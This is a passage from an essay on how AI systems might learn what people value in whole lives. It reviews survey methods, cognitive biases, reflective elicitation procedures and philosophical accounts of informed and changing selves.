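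Both methods need strong assumptions to give a number for one person. The time trade-off treats a life as the sum of its years, much as Parfit's summative theories do. The main drawback, according to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, is that the method works only if the value of a health state doesn't depend on how long it lasts. Suppose later years add less than earlier ones, so that the value of a life grows with the square root of its length. Someone who is indifferent between seven healthy years and ten with headaches then values the headache years at √7 / √10, or 0.84, instead of 0.7. In *The time horizon matters*, people's answers to both methods shifted when researchers changed the number of years in the question. Most studies use ten years, partly because an influential British study did.

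The two methods also tend to give different values for the same illness. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, valued three health states with both methods and found significant differences. They then corrected for people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains, for their distorted sense of probabilities and for the changing value of extra years. After these corrections, the differences disappeared. This suggests that both methods measure the same underlying preference. But the corrections required a detailed model of people's mistakes, and the researchers had to measure each kind of error as well as the preference.

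People's answers to these questions are only moderately stable. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* describes 21 people in Lebanon who repeated a standard gamble after three or four weeks. The agreement between their two sets of values was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. This can't be fairly compared with the lower figure of 0.49 for life stories, because a value on a continuous scale can shift slightly, while a choice between two lives either changes or stays the same. Six of the 21 also changed their minds about which of the two worst health states was worse.

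Researchers have begun to use gambles to study more than health. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), people gambled between descriptions of fictional characters' lives and also rated how satisfied each character would be. Some gambled first, so that their ratings couldn't influence their gambles.

### Years in poverty and years of life

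*For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2026) is the largest recent survey of this kind, and it is about money and length of life. In it, nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in a given number of years. A drug would let them live longer, but paying for it would leave their household in poverty for the rest of their lives.

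The researchers wanted to estimate θ, the share of a year's well-being that a person loses by being poor. If θ is 0, poverty does no harm, and if θ is 1, a year in poverty is as bad as losing the year altogether. Suppose someone can live for 10 more years at her current income or 15 more years in poverty. If she simply adds up the well-being in each year, she should take the drug when

15 × (1 − θ) > 10, which means θ < 1/3

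If she refuses, her θ is at least a third. With 20 extra years instead of 5, the threshold rises to two-thirds. Decerf and colleagues asked each person three such questions and varied the numbers between people. They then worked out what share of the population fell below each threshold. They didn't estimate θ for any individual, because three answers would have given a very imprecise result.

When the drug was free, 8 per cent of people had no interest in it. That share rose to 27 per cent when the drug would cost half of their household income, and to 53 per cent when it would leave them in poverty. The researchers conclude that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, and suggest 0.75 as a reasonable middle value. At 0.75, losing a year of life is as bad as spending about 1.33 years (1 / 0.75) in poverty.

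This is consistent with Jagelka's figure of three years' income for an extra year of life, because losing $7,000 a year out of $80,000 is unpleasant but leaves a person far above the poverty line. The comparison shows why "how much would you give up to live longer?" has no single answer that a system could learn and apply everywhere.

The averages were similar for men and women, across age groups and across levels of education. Showing some respondents photographs of homes at different income levels made little difference. The researchers also included questions that could reveal contradictions, such as refusing the drug when it offered many extra years but accepting it for fewer. They excluded people who contradicted themselves, but adding them back hardly changed the results.

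None of these checks shows that people know what a life in poverty would be like for them. Most respondents weren't poor, and people can't learn much from a photograph of a house about living in it for fifteen years. The estimates also varied between countries, from an average of 0.56 in Nigeria to 0.80 in Colombia, so a system that applied the overall average to everybody would misjudge many people.

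In their second round, Decerf and colleagues asked respondents whether people in their country would choose to be poor all their lives and die at 75, or never be poor and die at 50. Sixty-seven per cent picked the shorter life. If people value a life by adding up the value of each year, this again implies that θ is above a third, since 50 is two-thirds of 75. But respondents could have had reasons that no sum over years would capture. Someone might choose the longer life because she wants to meet her grandchildren, or the shorter one because she couldn't bear to raise children in poverty. Either reason would affect the estimate of θ as if it were an opinion about how bad it is to be poor for a year.

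## Errors in judging a life, and whether reflection corrects them

When someone prefers a shorter life without poverty to a longer life with it, her answer may express what she cares about, or she may have misjudged what the extra years would be like. Asking many more people wouldn't show which is true, because an error that most people share doesn't average out. A system that learns from their answers will record that error as a preference.

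Psychologists and economists have found several patterns that look like shared errors. Each could also be at least partly a preference, and it would be presumptuous for a system to correct people's preferences as if they were mistakes.

### How a life ends and how long it lasts

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked people to rate the lives of fictional characters. LitCharts' study guide to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes one of them, Jen, who never married and had no children. She was extremely happy all her life and died instantly and painlessly in a car crash. Some people read that she died at 30, and others at 60. In another version she lived for five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the rest.

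Doubling the length of Jen's life did not change the ratings, but adding five pleasant years lowered them substantially. Diener and colleagues call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. They also found a reverse effect, which they named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the novelist who survived Stalin's labour camps. People rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for extra years that were only moderately bad.

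Suppose that a superb year scores 10, a mildly pleasant one 4, a moderately bad one −4 and a terrible one −10.

| Life | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superb years | 300 | 10 |
| 60 superb years | 600 | 10 |
| 30 superb years, then 5 pleasant ones | 320 | 9.1 |
| 30 terrible years | −300 | −10 |
| 30 terrible years, then 5 moderately bad ones | −320 | −9.1 |

People's ratings follow the averages much better than the totals. But the effects were smaller when the weaker years fell in the middle of the life. Averaging can't fully explain this, because an average doesn't depend on when those years come, so people also seem to give extra weight to the ending.

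Whether this is an error depends on what participants were asked. According to LitCharts, they judged Jen's total happiness. If so, they were wrong, since five pleasant years can't reduce a total. It is less clear that people are wrong when they judge how good or desirable a life was. Someone may think, without being illogical, that a life is better if it ends at its height than if it tails off.

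One way to tell the two apart is to turn the rating into a decision. Suppose someone rates Jen's longer life lower, then imagines learning that their own next five years will be pleasant but a little flat. If they would much rather live those years than die tonight, and not only for their family's sake, they have a reason to doubt their rating.

The length of a life clearly affected people's choices in the life-story experiment, where they compared two lives side by side. Someone who rates Jen's life after reading only that she died at 30 has no version in which she died at 60 to compare it with. Asking for choices instead of ratings may therefore remove some of the bias toward ignoring length.

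The bias also affects an argument for ignoring momentary desires. Parfit expected to prefer fifty superb years to an endless life barely worth living. A person who judges lives by their typical quality and ignores their length would agree with him, whether or not he was right. The bias gives some support to McTaggart's suspicion that people fail to imagine very long periods, although how people compare 30 years with 60 is a poor guide to how they think about eternity.

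*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* reports that events after a person's death shift ratings of their life much as endings do. If a composer's manuscripts burn after she dies, the fire doesn't change how happy she was, so anyone who then rates her as less happy has made an error. Rating her life as less good may not be an error, because many people want their work to last, and whether it does is arguably a fact about their life as a whole.

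### Remembered pain and experienced pain

People also give little weight to duration when they judge their own past. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, distinguish an "experiencing self", which lives through about 20,000 moments in a waking day, from a "remembering self", which judges them afterwards. People tend to judge a remembered episode by its most intense moment and its last one, a habit Kahneman calls the peak/end rule.

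In one trial of an experiment, people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When they chose which trial to repeat, they tended to pick the longer one. Suppose the pain peaked at 8 at the 60-second mark in both trials, then fell to 6 by the end of the long one. The average of the peak and the end is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, even though the long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more.

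Kahneman and Riis call this preference misguided, and they seem right, since the extra cold water doesn't help anyone do what they plan to do. An experimenter could test this by telling people that the trials were identical for the first minute and letting them choose again. Anyone who switched would be treating their earlier choice as a mistake.

People aren't necessarily mistaken when they depart from the sum of their experiences. Kahneman and Riis measure experienced well-being by giving every moment equal weight and ignoring the order in which good and bad feelings come. The order of events matters only if it changes how someone feels, as when a heavy lunch spoils a game of tennis. Someone who cares how the parts of her life fit together can reject this measure. She may well care about this over ten years, though she is unlikely to over ninety seconds with a hand in cold water.

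Kahneman and Riis accept part of this point. They write that people "care deeply about the narrative of their life", and they withdraw Kahneman's earlier view that people's evaluations of their lives are just flawed measures of their happiness.

Memory affects both people's behaviour and their answers to questions, so excluding either kind of data wouldn't remove its effects. In a study of holidays that Kahneman and Riis cite, people's desire to repeat a trip depended on how much they remembered enjoying it, not on how much they enjoyed it at the time. The woman who chose the decade with the cello may have been remembering one wonderful concert at the end of a dull year of practice. If so, the same memory could also lead her to pay for more lessons.

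For everyday happiness, neglecting duration may do little harm. *The duration of daily activities has no impact on measures of overall wellbeing* collected reports from 217 students and a mixed group of 195 people through a mobile app for two to three weeks. Accounting for how long each activity lasted made no difference to the overall measures. But this result is an average across many activities, and someone comparing two hours of videos with a ten-minute call to her sister may still need to know which took longer.

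### What people expect from more money

Errors are easier to identify when people make predictions that researchers can check. In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) asked Americans how much an unexpected 20 per cent rise in income would add to life satisfaction over the next 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 100. To help respondents interpret the scale, the researchers told them that getting married is associated with a gain of 4.6 points and becoming unemployed with a loss of 5.2.

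The 2,775 people in the final sample expected the rise to add 5.2 points for the average person and 6.8 points for themselves, so on average they thought it would do more for them than getting married. The researchers estimated the true figure at about one point, using survey data and a study of lottery winners.

They explain the difference by adaptation. In their model,

satisfaction = a constant + (1 + θ) · β · income − θ · β · reference income

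where reference income is roughly what a person has become used to. Immediately after a rise, reference income hasn't changed, so each extra unit of income adds (1 + θ) · β. Once reference income catches up, the gain shrinks to β. Someone who remembers how good her last promotion felt, but not how the feeling faded, will expect the larger gain every time.

Adaptation could explain the whole error about the average person only if the immediate gain were at least 5.2 times the lasting one, which means a θ of at least 4.2. This seems high, so people may also have other mistaken ideas about money.

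But the error may also be smaller than it looks. The question was about the next 12 months, while the lottery study followed winners for many years. In the researchers' model, a rise brings more satisfaction at first than later, so some of the 5.2 points could be an accurate prediction.

Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião then showed the evidence to a random half of their respondents. Those who saw it expected a gain of 4.2 points for themselves, compared with 7.0 in the other group. A month later, about a third of this difference remained.

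All respondents also considered three pairs of jobs based on their own current or most recent one. In each pair, one job paid more but had a drawback, such as 20 per cent longer hours, a longer commute or six hours of sleep a night instead of eight. People said which job they would choose and, separately, which would make them more satisfied with their life. The economists Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones had already used this kind of comparison to study when people choose against their own predicted happiness. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (definitely the lower-paid job) to 4 (definitely the higher-paid job).

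| | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which job they would choose | 2.39 | 2.32 |
| Which job would make them more satisfied | 2.30 | 2.23 |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The evidence made people slightly less willing to choose the higher-paid job, which looks like the correction of an error. The average choice fell by about 0.08 when people's expectations of their own gain fell by 2.7 points. At that rate, removing the whole 5.8-point overestimate would lower the average choice only from 2.39 to about 2.22.

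The evidence didn't change the difference between what people would choose and what they thought would satisfy them. So the difference doesn't seem to come from overrating the satisfaction that money brings, and it might reflect a preference. Someone may take the better-paid job to support her parents, knowing she'll be less satisfied herself. But the difference could also come from an error the evidence didn't address, such as a habit of picking whichever option has the bigger number in it.

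The difference was larger for real decisions. An AI interviewer asked respondents about choices they were facing, such as whether to pursue a career in law or a passion for the circus. In the 1,711 cases the researchers could analyse, the difference was 0.16 without the evidence and 0.20 with it. People apparently have reasons for earning money besides the satisfaction it brings, at least when the decision is their own.

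Overrating money probably affects choices between life stories too. If a typical American overestimates how much $7,000 a year improves her life, she might give up more than that for an extra healthy year once she corrected her mistake.

### Showing people their contradictions

Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião could correct people's predictions because they had evidence to show them. For many choices between lives, no such evidence exists, so a designer has to work with the person's own answers. One option is to look for contradictions in those answers and ask the person to reconsider.

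In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) tried this with 596 students at Cornell University. The students first made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions framed the same decision in different ways, so anyone who followed the axioms of expected utility theory (rules for consistent choice) would have answered them alike. The researchers then showed them their conflicting answers and let them reconsider.

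On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms. The exception involved a "counterfactual reference point", roughly a comparison with how things might have been.

The procedure assumes, as Benjamin and colleagues openly state, that people's reconsidered choices are closer to their real preferences than their initial ones. This is plausible when the options differ only in wording. Suppose the woman accepts a decade in which she plays the cello on 60 per cent of evenings but rejects one in which she doesn't play on 40 per cent of them. These are the same decade, so the wording must have affected at least one of her answers.

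But greater consistency is weak evidence for the assumption. If someone changes one of two conflicting answers, she becomes consistent even if she chose which to change by tossing a coin. Even if she answers both questions again at random, she will agree with herself half the time, when before she didn't at all.

Comparing how people resolve the same conflict would be more informative. If 80 out of 100 people keep their answer to one wording and drop their answer to the other, the second wording was probably misleading. If they split evenly, reconsidering has made each of them consistent but gives little evidence of what they prefer.

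Someone can also respond to a contradiction by rejecting the rule. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people whether they wanted their choices to follow such axioms, which let a person reject the axiom and keep the choice. This might be reasonable for the Cornell students' exception. A person who turned down a place at a conservatoire may care about the musician she could have become, and she isn't obviously confused.

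### A dialogue about respectful behaviour

Contradictions show someone that she needs to think again but don't help her decide what to think. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law describe a system that tries to help by discussing examples with her. The system learns what she means by a value such as respect, and uses the conversation to judge whether an AI agent's behaviour lives up to that value.

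In the first loop, the person works out what she thinks:

1. The system sorts recordings of the agent's behaviour into groups and picks a typical example from each, so that she sees a wide range.
2. She says whether each example is respectful and why.
3. A language model guesses which features of the behaviour she is relying on, and suggests others that she might consider.
4. She explains why these features do or don't matter to her. If her view has changed, she starts again. Otherwise she confirms that it is stable and moves on.

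In the second loop, the system looks for gaps in what it has learned:

1. A language model reads the whole conversation and estimates the probability that she would call each of a new set of examples respectful.
2. The system measures its uncertainty about each example as 1 minus the difference between the probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.1.
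3. It asks her about the most uncertain example and adds her explanation to the record.
4. It repeats this until its greatest uncertainty falls below a set threshold.

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 30 people. Twenty-one judged whether an agent that picked apples near other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully, and nine judged what a self-driving car should do when somebody was going to get hurt. The participants then labelled 50 scenarios themselves, and the researchers checked how well the system predicted some of these labels.

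In the apple study, the system was 68 per cent accurate, compared with 59 per cent for a similar system that collected people's explanations without the reflective dialogue. In the car study, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the apple study and 12 in the car study, but the car study had only nine people, so the true gain there could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

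Simply collecting more labels sometimes worked better. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 labels from one person predicted that person's other labels with 79 per cent accuracy. The same approach reached only 59 per cent in the apple study, where people disagreed more about what mattered. One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each considered seven features. Dialogue is probably most useful when people's standards vary this much and each person can judge only a few examples. Choices between whole lives seem to fit these conditions, but these studies did not test them.

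The dialogue may have improved accuracy by helping people express what they already thought, or by changing what they thought, since several participants revised their definitions of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Everyone labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, so a record of the conversation would predict the labels better in either case. A comparison group that labelled the scenarios without the dialogue would help show how much the conversation changed people's judgements.

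### Asking what people find meaningful

Asking two people whether they value respect won't reveal much if they use the word for different standards. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values more precisely, as criteria that people use in making choices and that aren't merely instrumental. This definition draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want one that is open and one that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

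Their procedure, called moral graph elicitation, starts with an interview. A chatbot asks what the person pays attention to when she makes a certain kind of choice, sets aside whatever is merely instrumental and summarises the rest on a "values card". If she offers a slogan, it asks about meaningful choices she has made. People then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in a given situation. One value counts as wiser than another for someone if, after learning to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. The first might clarify what was important about the second, or balance it against something else that matters. The moral graph records these judgements and the situations they apply to.

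Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive questions about how a chatbot should reply. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked for advice. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the resulting graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. The highest-ranked values often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had chosen these women as experts.

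An interview like this could show why the woman chose the cello decade. If an interviewer asked what she pays attention to on a good evening, she might describe the moment when four players come in together and not mention technique or applause. A designer would then have reason to suggest a quartet instead of private lessons.

The chatbot's questions about past choices also bring behaviour back into the evidence. Anyone using the strict version would have to decide whether the woman's story about the night she played until two in the morning is an endorsement or behavioural data.

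The test for what counts as a value may exclude too much. Few people would say they cherish a good night's sleep or half an hour of silly videos after a bad day, but most people's lives would be worse without such things. The interview may also favour what sounds noble over what genuinely attracts someone, and genuine attraction is what matters on Heathwood's theory.

The high approval figures also don't show that the cards were accurate. In the study by Sabouri and colleagues, the style of advice that people liked best didn't clearly help them. A person could strongly approve of a card that describes her as slightly wiser than she is.

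In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) use this method as an example of what they call thick models of value, which specify what can count as a value and how values support each other. They argue that a ranking of options cannot represent reasons. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or pressured by others.

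They also object to correcting preferences by asking what people would want with full information, because somebody has to decide which information counts. The objection applies to Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião's experiment, in which people learned how little a pay rise adds to satisfaction but not, say, how much easier it makes leaving a bad marriage. Both facts are relevant, and they could easily push someone's choice in opposite directions.

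Edelman and colleagues prefer to judge changes one step at a time. A new value might improve on an old one by correcting an error or an omission. When honesty conflicts with tact, for example, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first. Someone who moves to the new value can say what she has learned, which she couldn't do if an app had worn down her interest in the old one. This is a sensible way to tell growth from drift, but they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and they leave open how to tell whether an AI is helping people think or manipulating them.

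### When to stop reflecting

All of these procedures need a rule for when to stop. The first loop of the reflective dialogue ends when a person says her view is stable, but she might say this because she is tired. The second ends when the language model's confidence is high enough, but the model could still be wrong, and the person could still be unsure. To limit how long people spent, Blair and colleagues allowed only one pass through each loop, so their studies can't show where further reflection would have led.

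Views that seem stable within a session can also change over a month. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião asked people who hadn't seen the evidence to repeat their predictions of how much a 20 per cent rise would do for them. The test-retest correlation was 0.87 within a single survey but 0.46 after about a month. Memory may explain some of the difference, as may real changes over the month, such as a large hospital bill. Either way, an interviewer who checks for stability at the end of a session will find much more of it than one who returns a month later.

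It would be stricter to require the same answer at several sessions, weeks apart. If someone is guessing between two lives, the probability that she gives the same answer in all of k sessions is

(1/2)^(k − 1)

Half of all guessers would pass with two sessions, a quarter with three and about 6 per cent with five. But the rule would also reject people who changed their minds for a good reason, such as learning something between sessions, and such changes are a large part of what reflection is for.

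Forgetting makes stopping even harder. The evidence about income lost about two-thirds of its effect within a month. Suppose the woman turns down a promotion just after reading the evidence and wants it again four weeks later, when she has forgotten most of what she read. Her earlier choice was better informed, but she no longer stands by it. A system could remind her of the evidence and ask again, but it would have to decide how often it could do this without nagging her.

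### Whether different questions lead to the same answer

The order of the questions could determine which preferences a person settles on after reflection. Suppose the woman prefers the cello decade to the video decade, the video decade to ten years of promotions and long hours, and the promotions to the cello. These preferences form a cycle, and she can break it by reversing any one of them.

| The preference she reverses | Her new ranking |
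|---|---|
| Cello over videos | Videos, promotions, cello |
| Videos over promotions | Promotions, cello, videos |
| Promotions over cello | Cello, videos, promotions |

All three rankings are consistent, and each puts a different decade first. If she tends to revise whichever choice the interviewer asks about last, the order of the questions will determine how she spends the next ten years.

The same could happen with values. Klingefjord and colleagues don't assume any final standard of wisdom, only that people can recognise when one value improves on another. A person might make a series of genuine improvements and arrive at a different life depending on whether she started by asking what she owes her friends or whether she has a duty to develop her talent. That needn't be a defect, since more than one life may be worth endorsing. But a system that learns only which life she ended up endorsing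 would have no evidence that she could have come to endorse another.

Researchers can test whether the order of questions affects what people endorse by randomly assigning similar people to different orders and comparing the results. If 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other end up endorsing the cello, the order has affected at least some of them, even if every individual is consistent and sincere. Putting one person through the process twice wouldn't work, because she would remember the first time.

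Consistency is easy to achieve. Someone who always picks the higher income will never contradict herself, and neither will someone who always picks the longer life. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, since reversing all of a person's preferences leaves them just as consistent. Consistency is useful mainly for finding mistakes, because when two answers conflict, at least one probably needs another look. But a consistent set of answers may still all be wrong in the same direction.

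If people who began with different views and answered the questions in different orders came to agree, that would be better evidence, because it would suggest that neither the starting point nor the order was responsible for the result. But they might still agree because they share a bias. If nearly everyone overestimates how much a higher income would improve their life, and nobody tells them otherwise, people could reflect for months in different ways and all conclude that they should take a promotion.

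## Which moment of a life has the authority to endorse it

Someone can reflect for months, correct every mistake she finds and still judge a life in a way she would have rejected ten years earlier. Even if she makes no errors, her judgment can depend on her standpoint, meaning the time and state of mind from which she judges. A system that learns from her endorsements needs a way to decide which standpoint counts.

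Parfit raises the problem by imagining that he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, knowing what both would be like. He stays at home and never regrets it, which seems to show that reading gave him the better evening. But if he had gone to the party, he would never have regretted that either. This reasoning implies that each evening would have been better than the other, which is a contradiction.

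The woman choosing between the cello and videos could be in the same position. If she would be glad of either decade after living it, asking her at the end will only confirm whichever one she got.

### How glad she would be

Parfit's remedy is to compare the strength of the preferences he would have had in each alternative. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read *King Lear*, reading gives him the better evening. This also means a different life could have been better for someone who is always glad of the one she chose.

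The remedy is harder to apply to becoming a parent. Suppose a woman without children prefers to stay that way, with a strength of 3. If she has a child, she will prefer being a parent, with a strength of 9. Comparing strengths favours having the child, and many parents would agree. But much of the later preference's strength may come from love for that particular child, and she would probably love whichever child she had.

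Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a case where the moment of endorsement matters. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Either way, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that child instead of the other. If we compare only how glad she would be afterwards, the options tie, but she should obviously wait. Pettigrew breaks the tie with Deborah's strong present preference for waiting.

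He also argues that gladness is the wrong thing to compare. In another of his examples, a laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. One is pill A followed by lemon sorbet, and the other is pill B followed by dark chocolate ice cream. The pills change how much a diner likes each dessert. Pettigrew gives no scores, but these fit his description.

| | Lemon sorbet | Dark chocolate ice cream |
|---|---|---|
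| After pill A | 8 | 10 |
| After pill B | −8 | −7 |

A diner who takes pill A gets a dessert she loves, although she wishes she had the other one. A diner who takes pill B gets a dessert she hates, but she is glad it wasn't the sorbet. The first menu is clearly better because its dessert rates 8 and the second's rates −7, even though only the second diner prefers the dessert she got.

This is a problem for anyone who learns preferences from choices. A diner's choices after pill A could show that she prefers chocolate by 2, and her choices after pill B that she prefers it by 1. Neither set of choices would show the 8 or the −7, because comparisons fix only the differences between scores. In the same way, the woman's choices at the end of each decade would show how much she preferred one decade to the other from that standpoint, but not which decade was better for her. To find that out, a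 designer would need another measure whose scale means the same thing from both standpoints. Pettigrew compares mixing scales to averaging the Earth's temperature with one hemisphere in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

Even with a common scale, the life with the highest score may not be the best one. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines being devoted to his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would erase these attachments and leave him wanting only to read about science. He would then read obsessively and happily, and be more satisfied over his lifetime than if he had refused. If we judge the two lives by satisfaction, he should take the pill.

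The essay argues that if the man prefers not to take the pill, taking it could be worse for him. He will have the new desires only if he takes it, so if he refuses, he isn't neglecting anything he will ever want. On this view, we have reason to satisfy people's preferences but not to create new preferences in order to satisfy them. This seems right about the pill, but the simplest version of the view also implies that the childless woman should ignore the love she would feel for a child, since she will feel that love only if she has one. That seems too strict, though it is hard to say exactly what distinguishes the two cases.

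### Judges with full information

We could look for a better standpoint instead of comparing ordinary ones. People often want things because they lack information, like the woman in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is what he would now want if he foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of everything he could do. Parfit points out that Sidgwick then rejected this account because even a fully informed person might have irrational desires.

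A fully informed person also has different needs from everyone else. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that someone who knows everything has no reason to look up a film's start time, as an ordinary filmgoer would. Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, something is good for a person if her informed self, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it.

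Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that such an adviser can't want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her. Its recommendations are therefore limited by what it could reliably convey to her. If the woman couldn't grasp what is so good about playing in a quartet until she had done it for years, her informed self's enthusiasm might not be a reason for her to want it now.

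Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his objections, as crazy88 and the co-author explain it, is that the informed self would also change over time. The woman's informed self might recommend the cello at thirty and medicine at sixty, and choosing one over the other seems arbitrary.

A deeper objection starts from two claims. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. After ten years in a quartet, the woman might find short videos unbearable. After ten years of short videos, she might find a quartet too slow. There are two ways she could try to gain experience of both:

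- She lives the lives one after another and remembers each. Her memories of the first then colour the second.
- She forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and with all those memories she may no longer be able to judge any of the lives properly.

Sobel adds that recovering so many memories might drive her insane. If it didn't, her informed self might see her ordinary life as we would see our own lives after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

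Norlin (1995) reviews a related objection by Connie Rosati. Unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" requires acquiring new tastes, because each life cultivates feelings that the other suppresses. Rosati argues that a judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that this makes the judge hard to imagine but doesn't prove that she is impossible. He also suggests requiring the judge to know only what the person is capable of knowing, a standard he thinks Rosati might accept.

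These objections are much more damaging to a definition of a person's good than to a method of estimating it. crazy88 and their co-author point out that a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while an AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and reaches a similar conclusion. Gwern thinks the argument fails without its assumption that the judge must never make a mistake.

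People can also judge some lives without living them. A commenter on Gwern's piece imagines Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to try both days to know which is better. The reply was that anyone can see that a program consisting of the word "halt" will halt, but this doesn't solve the general problem of which programs halt. Likewise, easy comparisons between lives don't show that hard ones have answers, and a system can leave the hard ones to the person.

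If the woman's informed selves at thirty and sixty disagree because one of them has made a mistake, better information should bring them closer together. But if she has become a different sort of person, there may be no error to correct and no single answer to estimate. crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, starting at different times and developing in different ways, and letting them vote and trade with each other like members of a parliament. They acknowledge that no member could compare her own life with every other, and that if most possible lives drove the person mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament could be mad. More ordinary choices about which members to include can also affect the result. If the designer simulates two musical futures for every non-musical one, the cello may have a two-thirds majority before any debate.

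### Transformative experiences

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that ordinary people face a version of this problem when they make certain major decisions. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes two ways an experience can transform someone. It can teach her something she couldn't have learned otherwise, such as how durian tastes, or it can change what she cares about. Becoming a parent typically does both.

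Paul concludes in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that a person can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy call having a child "a leap of faith". *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) disagrees and maintains that people can make this decision rationally.

Whether they can depends partly on which of the two transformations is causing the problem. A person who can't imagine parenthood can still ask how it went for others. Their answers can improve her predictions even though, according to the encyclopedia, she can't learn from them what it will be like to be her afterwards. If 80 out of 100 people much like her were glad five years later, that is useful evidence, much as data on lottery winners helped people predict what a pay rise would do for them.

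Such evidence doesn't help with the change in values, because all 100 people answered as parents, which is the standpoint she would have only after having a child. If she cares about her friends and her work now, but expects to care much less about them as a parent, then being happy with the exchange afterwards wouldn't settle whether she should make it.

The life-story experiment leaves the same question open. If a story were about a folk musician like Mia, a respondent who can't stand folk music might imagine living that life with her own tastes or with Mia's, and could reasonably answer differently in each case.

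### Past, present and future selves

Pettigrew has spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child. At present he would dislike having less time for his friends, but he has watched some friends become parents and come to value time with their children more. He proposes treating a person as a group of selves at different times and taking a weighted average of their values:

value of a life = w₁ · U₁ + w₂ · U₂ + ... + wₙ · Uₙ

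Each U is the value one self would place on the life if the person led it, and the weights add up to 1.

His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now gives police work a score of 3 and conservation 5, because police work would leave her little room for self-direction. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will give the job a score of 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w. Then

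police = 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w

conservation = 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5

| Weight on her present self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.70 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.70 | 5.10 | 5 | Police |
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 5 | Police |

The recommended career changes when w is 5/7, or about 0.71. Two designers could agree about everything Aneri values, now and later, and still recommend different careers because one set w to 0.70 and the other to 0.75.

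Pettigrew finds almost no rational rules for setting the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one, for example because they share its memories or values, or made sacrifices that benefited it. Suppose Fernando can now commit a tenth of his pension savings to charity, but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. The more strongly his future self objects, the further its values are from his present ones and the less weight it gets, so it can't outweigh his present self simply by having extreme preferences. The same rule could protect Arneson from the pill by giving less weight to the self he would become after taking it.

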